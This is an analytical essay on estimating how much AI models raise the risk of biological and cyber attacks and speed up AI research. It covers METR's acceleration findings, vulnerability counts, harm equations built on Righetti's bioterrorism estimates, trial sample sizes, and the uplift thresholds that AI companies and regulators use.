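A steeper trend doesn't show what made it steeper. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speedup. Employees said AI was helping with their research, mostly as an assistant and not by doing whole projects alone. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

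According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best estimate was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considered the figure very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace had risen from 100 to 200 and AI accounted for 80 of the extra 100, the pace without AI's contribution would be 120, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. If AI's share were only 50%, the pace without it would be 150 and the multiplier about 1.3.

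These figures describe the effect of AI beyond what it was already contributing before October 2025. Anthropic's staff already had Claude then, so the earlier trend isn't a baseline without AI. AI's total effect on Anthropic's research could be larger than the change METR measured.

Some of the acceleration could also come from new training methods that people developed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models show that one new technique can change the trend. But developers began releasing them in late 2024, so they can't by themselves explain a change in late 2025. METR thinks that causes other than AI use probably contributed substantially to the acceleration in late 2025.

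Employees' estimates were far higher than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. These answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole wouldn't be 12 times as fast, because people also wait for experiments, computing power and one another.

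METR lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's practical effects.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but it said the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said revealing what was driving the speedup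 could help other companies go faster.

McCandlish's reason may be good, but it doesn't make the 80% figure easier to assess. The evidence that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster is fairly strong. The claim that AI caused most of the change depends much more on trusting METR, which had better access than any other outside group but couldn't observe how Anthropic would have done without AI.

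### Counting vulnerabilities and attacks

If AI is helping attackers, one might expect more attacks. The easiest figures to find are counts of software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected several of these counts.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
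| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

These increases are large, but they aren't estimates of uplift to attackers. Researchers and software companies look for vulnerabilities to fix them, and some AI companies help pay for this work. Anthropic, for instance, said in April 2026 that it would donate up to $100 million in credits for it. A rise in disclosures could therefore mean that attackers have fewer vulnerabilities left to use.

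The labels on the records also don't show how much of the rise came from AI. At least 18 of OpenSSL's 39 vulnerabilities in 2026 were AI discoveries, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's had any sign of AI involvement. Some discoverers may not have mentioned that they used AI. Microsoft also dates each vulnerability by when it discloses the fix, so a backlog of older discoveries could look like a sudden increase.

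Counts of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited are more relevant, and they have grown much less. The security company VulnCheck's count of exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while disclosures rose by 45%. The number exploited per disclosure therefore fell by about a quarter.

That fall is weak evidence that AI isn't helping attackers. Defenders' extra discoveries increase the number of disclosures, which would lower the ratio even if attackers were also becoming more successful. Exploitation can also be discovered months or years after a flaw is disclosed. And a list of exploited vulnerabilities doesn't count victims, so if AI lets a criminal use one flaw against 1,000 companies instead of ten, the list still grows by only one.

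Counting attacks directly would solve that last problem, but not the others. The number of successful attacks on record is

attempts × success rate × share detected × share of those reported.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 10% succeed. If victims detect half of the successful attacks and report 80% of those, the record contains 40 attacks. If better monitoring raises the share detected to 75%, the record contains 60, a 50% increase with no uplift. Lower reporting can also hide real uplift. If AI doubles the success rate to 20%, and victims detect half of the successful attacks but report only 40% of those, the record still contains 40.

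An analyst can test for some of these changes. If companies have kept old network logs, the analyst can search them with today's detection tools to see how many earlier attacks went unnoticed. Better detection has less effect on counts of attacks that victims can hardly miss, such as ransomware, though victims may still keep these quiet. If recorded attacks rise sharply only where monitoring has improved, better detection is the likelier explanation. Even if successful attacks have really increased, the analyst would need a further comparison to show that AI was the cause, since attackers may also have become more numerous or better funded.

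Biological attacks are too rare for any of this to work. Suppose such attacks happen once a decade on average and AI doubles the rate. Over the next ten years, there would be a 41% chance of seeing one attack or none. If AI had no effect, there would still be a 26% chance of seeing two or more.

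## From an uplift estimate to a decision about risk

An uplift trial estimates how much a model changes people's chance of success. To estimate harm, an analyst also needs to know how many people will try and how much damage each success would do.

### Attempts, success and damage

Suppose attackers make N attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each success does an amount of harm H. With subscript 0 for a world without the model and 1 for a world with it,

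added harm = N<sub>0</sub> × (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) × H + (N<sub>1</sub> − N<sub>0</sub>) × p<sub>1</sub> × H.

The first term covers attempts that would have happened anyway and are now more likely to succeed. The second covers attempts by people who wouldn't have tried without the model. If the model also makes successful attacks more damaging, the analyst has to add a third term.

The table assumes 100 attempts a year and 50 deaths per success, and compares two models that each double the success rate.

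| Success rate | Ratio | Extra successes per year | Extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 2 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 10% → 20% | 2 | 10 | 500 |

The second model does 100 times as much harm, but a threshold based on the ratio would treat the two alike. A threshold based on the difference in success rates would separate them, though the right threshold depends on the kind of attack. If each success killed a million people instead of 50, the rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would add 100,000 expected deaths a year.

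Extra attempts can matter as much as a higher success rate. If the second model also raises the number of attempts from 100 to 150, because attackers think they have a real chance, it adds another 50 × 0.2 × 50 = 500 deaths. Attempts could also fall, for instance if people fear the developer is monitoring their chats. A trial can't measure either change, because researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt.

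*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates every term for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. The table gives its central estimates of how many people could make a dangerous virus under laboratory conditions, now and with a future AI system that coaches them.

| Group | People | Able to do it now | Able to do it with AI |
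|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or maths | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

Righetti multiplies these figures by the share who could overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths it would cause. He estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year if nobody took further precautions. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%.

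Multiplying Righetti's central estimates directly shows where the added risk comes from, although it gives slightly higher annual chances than his simulations (0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it). Graduates with bachelor's degrees account for about 70% of the increase and PhDs for only 10%, even though the PhDs' success rate rises by twice as many percentage points. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of people without PhDs who try. If that share stayed the same, the annual chance would rise only to 0.8%. Nearly half of the added risk therefore comes from more people trying, which no uplift trial could detect.

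The share who would try is also one of the hardest inputs to estimate. Righetti based his estimate for graduates partly on judgements about which past attackers might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could, and counted about two in 30 years. His 90% range for the annual chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. Because that range is so wide, the model is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for producing a number to act on.

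### What it takes to rule out a danger

A trial with no significant uplift has failed to show that the model helps. To show that any help is tolerably small, a developer should decide before the trial how much uplift it could accept, then check whether the upper end of the interval around the uplift estimate is below that limit. If the limit is 5 percentage points, for example, the upper end must be below 5 points.

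| 95% interval for the uplift, in points | Significant uplift? | Rules out more than 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 3 | no | yes |
| −4 to 12 | no | no |
| 1 to 4 | yes | yes |
| 2 to 15 | yes | no |

In the second row, a developer could truthfully report no significant uplift from a model that might add 12 points. In the third, the model almost certainly helps, but by a tolerable amount. The Active Site trial's interval reached 6.9 points, so its result would meet a limit of 10 points but not one of 5.

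Small limits require very large trials. The next table assumes that the true success rate is 5% in both arms, so the model adds nothing. It shows roughly how many participants a trial needs for an 80% chance of ruling out uplift as large as the limit, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Largest tolerable uplift | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 |
| 5 points | 235 |
| 2 points | 1,470 |
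| 1 point | 5,870 |

The limit on uplift should come from the harm equation. If the number of attempts stays the same, the largest tolerable uplift is the tolerable added harm divided by N × H, the number of attempts times the harm per success. With 100 attempts a year and 50 deaths per success, if the tolerable added harm is 50 deaths a year, the largest tolerable uplift is 1 percentage point.

Righetti's estimates imply a much stricter limit. With his higher figure for how many graduates would try, each percentage point increase in the share able to succeed adds about 0.08 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. A developer unwilling to raise that chance by more than 1 in 10,000 could accept an uplift of only about 0.13 percentage points. A trial would need over 70,000 people per arm to rule out a larger uplift, even if only 1% of graduates succeed without the model.

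For the worst attacks, then, no affordable trial could show that a model is safe to release without safeguards. Such a trial could show that the uplift isn't enormous, but the case for release would also need other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks essential knowledge or that its safeguards work.

### What each mistake costs

Since a trial will usually leave some doubt, a developer has to decide how much doubt justifies a precaution. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a real danger and F the cost of a false alarm. If the precaution would prevent the harm, it is worth taking when

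q × M > (1 − q) × F.

If missing a danger is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1%.

False alarms harm legitimate users. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, switches to a less capable model when its safeguards flag a biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Before then, people asking about symptoms or laboratory results often got the weaker model unnecessarily. But Anthropic could correct the problem within weeks, which is a reason to start with strict filters and relax them later. Withholding a useful model altogether does more harm and should require stronger evidence.

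Anthropic followed similar reasoning in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. It said it had not shown that the model gave dangerous uplift to people with basic scientific training, but could no longer confidently rule it out. OpenAI also acted before the evidence was complete. It said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was putting safeguards in place while still investing in laboratory uplift studies.

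In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified. These conclusions are compatible because a precaution can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely.

### Anthropic's thresholds

In 2025, Anthropic used numerical thresholds for its planning trial of Claude Opus 4. Citing its own threat analysis, it said that an uplift ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. It listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the ratio of 5.

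Ho and Berg point out that the control group scored 25%, so reaching the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, would have required a score of 125%. No model could have reached it unless the rubric allowed scores above 100%. The lower threshold required a score of 70%, which was achievable.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out danger. Anthropic was right to be cautious, given how small the groups were. If the published margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the upper end is about 2.5, which supports Anthropic's decision to give it lighter protections. But if the margins are standard errors, the trial could not rule out a ratio above 2.8 for either model.

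Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed the 2.8 threshold, but the company had changed how it used these trials. It applied strong protections to any model about as capable as Opus 4 or better, and reserved the trials for weaker models that might not need those protections. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but fewer trials now measure how much the most capable models help.

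The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 defines its thresholds for weapons uplift in words rather than numbers. One threshold covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones, compared with a world with only the best AI models of 2023. At the first threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

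The new wording is closer to the harm equation, since it refers to the chance of catastrophe rather than a score on a written plan. But outsiders can't easily check a judgement about what counts as "significant". In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the revised threshold covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a new weapon.

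The policy does give a number for AI research. One way for a model to cross that threshold is for AI progress to reach twice both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause.

This threshold differs from uplift, which compares progress with what would have happened without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed from 100 units a year to 50 without AI, but AI kept it at 100. AI would have doubled that slower pace, yet progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic says this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the policy is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

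### Other companies and the law

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous new capabilities. A model has "High" biological or chemical capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, as quoted in ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so it doesn't rise as new models are released.

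The definition doesn't specify how many novices the model must help. As ailabwatch points out, it could mean 0.01% of them or all of them. Among Righetti's 20 million graduates, that range runs from 2,000 people to all 20 million. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* treated two new models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind has relied mostly on automated tests, and the Future of Life Institute listed no human trials for it in July 2025. Ho and Berg classified about 80% of its biological risk tests as question-and-answer benchmarks, compared with 50% at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic. A low benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because people may be unable to use correct answers to do the work successfully.

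GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, which depends on whether a model will "materially contribute" to serious harm. That phrase requires a causal link, but it doesn't specify a baseline or an amount of uplift. If a model saved a successful attacker one month of work, a regulator would have to decide whether that contribution was material.

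Some policies also take other companies' models into account. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), OpenAI may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic's policy allows a similar argument, but the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report when that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed. An important safeguard against moving baselines is Anthropic's statement that it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

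### Do trials overstate or understate real uplift?

The harm equation uses success rates for real attackers, but a trial measures volunteers working on a substitute task. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concerns that hands-on skill, uncertain biological data and differences between environments make it hard to set credible baselines. Some differences between trials and real attacks make uplift look too small, while others make it look too large.

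Trials may understate uplift because many participants have little practice with AI. They also have less time, and usually less determination, than an attacker willing to spend a year on a project. Anthropic expects most non-experts to need AI help over weeks or months, so a two-day planning exercise may miss much of the benefit. METR adds that outside developers could take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial completed at release can't measure the effect of those tools.

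On the other hand, trials can overstate uplift if the task is easier than a real attack. Researchers often divide the work into manageable parts and supply equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. Participants also don't have to hide their work or worry about arrest. A model that explains a procedure well may help much less with these problems.

But leaving out practical obstacles doesn't always exaggerate uplift. Suppose a model raises laboratory success from 10% to 20%.

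| Share of people with laboratory success who overcome the other obstacles | Overall success | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as the trial assumes | 10% → 20% | 10 points |
| 25%, with or without the model | 2.5% → 5% | 2.5 points |
| 25% without the model, 50% with it | 2.5% → 10% | 7.5 points |

In the second row, the trial overstates the uplift fourfold but gives the right ratio. In the third, it still overstates the uplift but understates the ratio, giving 2 when the true ratio is 4. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a laboratory trial alone, so they need separate evidence on how much models help with planning and logistics.

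Success in the laboratory and success at the remaining stages are probably linked too. Righetti's reviewers pointed out that someone capable or persistent enough to succeed in the laboratory is more likely than the average person to overcome the remaining obstacles. If 10% of people pass the laboratory stage and half of those could handle the rest, 5% of people could do both. Multiplying the 10% by the share of people in general who could handle the rest, say 20%, would give only 2%.

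Nobody knows whether the overall error makes the estimated risk too high or too low. Trials that supply materials probably overstate the absolute chance of a successful attack in both arms. They may still understate how much a model improves that chance, particularly for someone who has used AI for years. An analyst should therefore calculate harm under several assumptions about practice, time and obstacles, and check whether any plausible combination would change the decision.

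Trial results also go out of date as models improve. Running trials more often would help.

### Trials twice a year

In a February 2026 post for METR, Righetti proposed a schedule for doing this, based on his work on the Active Site trial. That trial took four people over a year to set up and run. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so testing every new model this way would be impractical.

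Righetti instead proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, and more often later, with quick benchmarks for each model released in between. A trial would show how benchmark scores relate to what people can do. If novices gained little from a model that scored 60% on a benchmark, a similar score for the next model would be mildly reassuring. A score of 90% would be much harder to interpret, because no trial would have tested people with such a capable model.

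Ho and Berg had also suggested in-depth studies about every six months. Righetti adds that if decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could recruit participants continuously and give newcomers the latest models.

Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million, compared with $1.9 million for the Active Site trial. Benchmarks cost little to rerun, but models soon outscore experts on most of them, and those benchmarks are then much less useful for ruling out risk. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million, far less than the roughly $100 billion in annual damage Righetti estimated for his AI scenario. He thinks the main constraint is finding people who can run such trials well.

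Teams of experts trying to develop something new would be harder to study than novices following established methods, partly because success is harder to define and the research needs closer oversight. Righetti recommends starting pilot studies now. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop.

Righetti's schedule depends on being able to reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds dangerous uplift. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

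His own estimates show how much the delay could matter. If a model added 12,000 expected deaths a year, a six-month wait would result in 6,000 expected deaths. Even with only a 5% chance that a new model had reached that level, the wait would result in 300 expected deaths. The delay could also be longer than six months, since Righetti's post appeared about six months after the Active Site participants had finished.

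The developer of a downloadable model needs the evidence before release because it can't take back the copies. The developer could first offer the model only through its own servers and publish the files after a trial. But people could keep building better tools around the downloaded model for years, so its developer should require a wider margin of safety than a company that can still change its safeguards.
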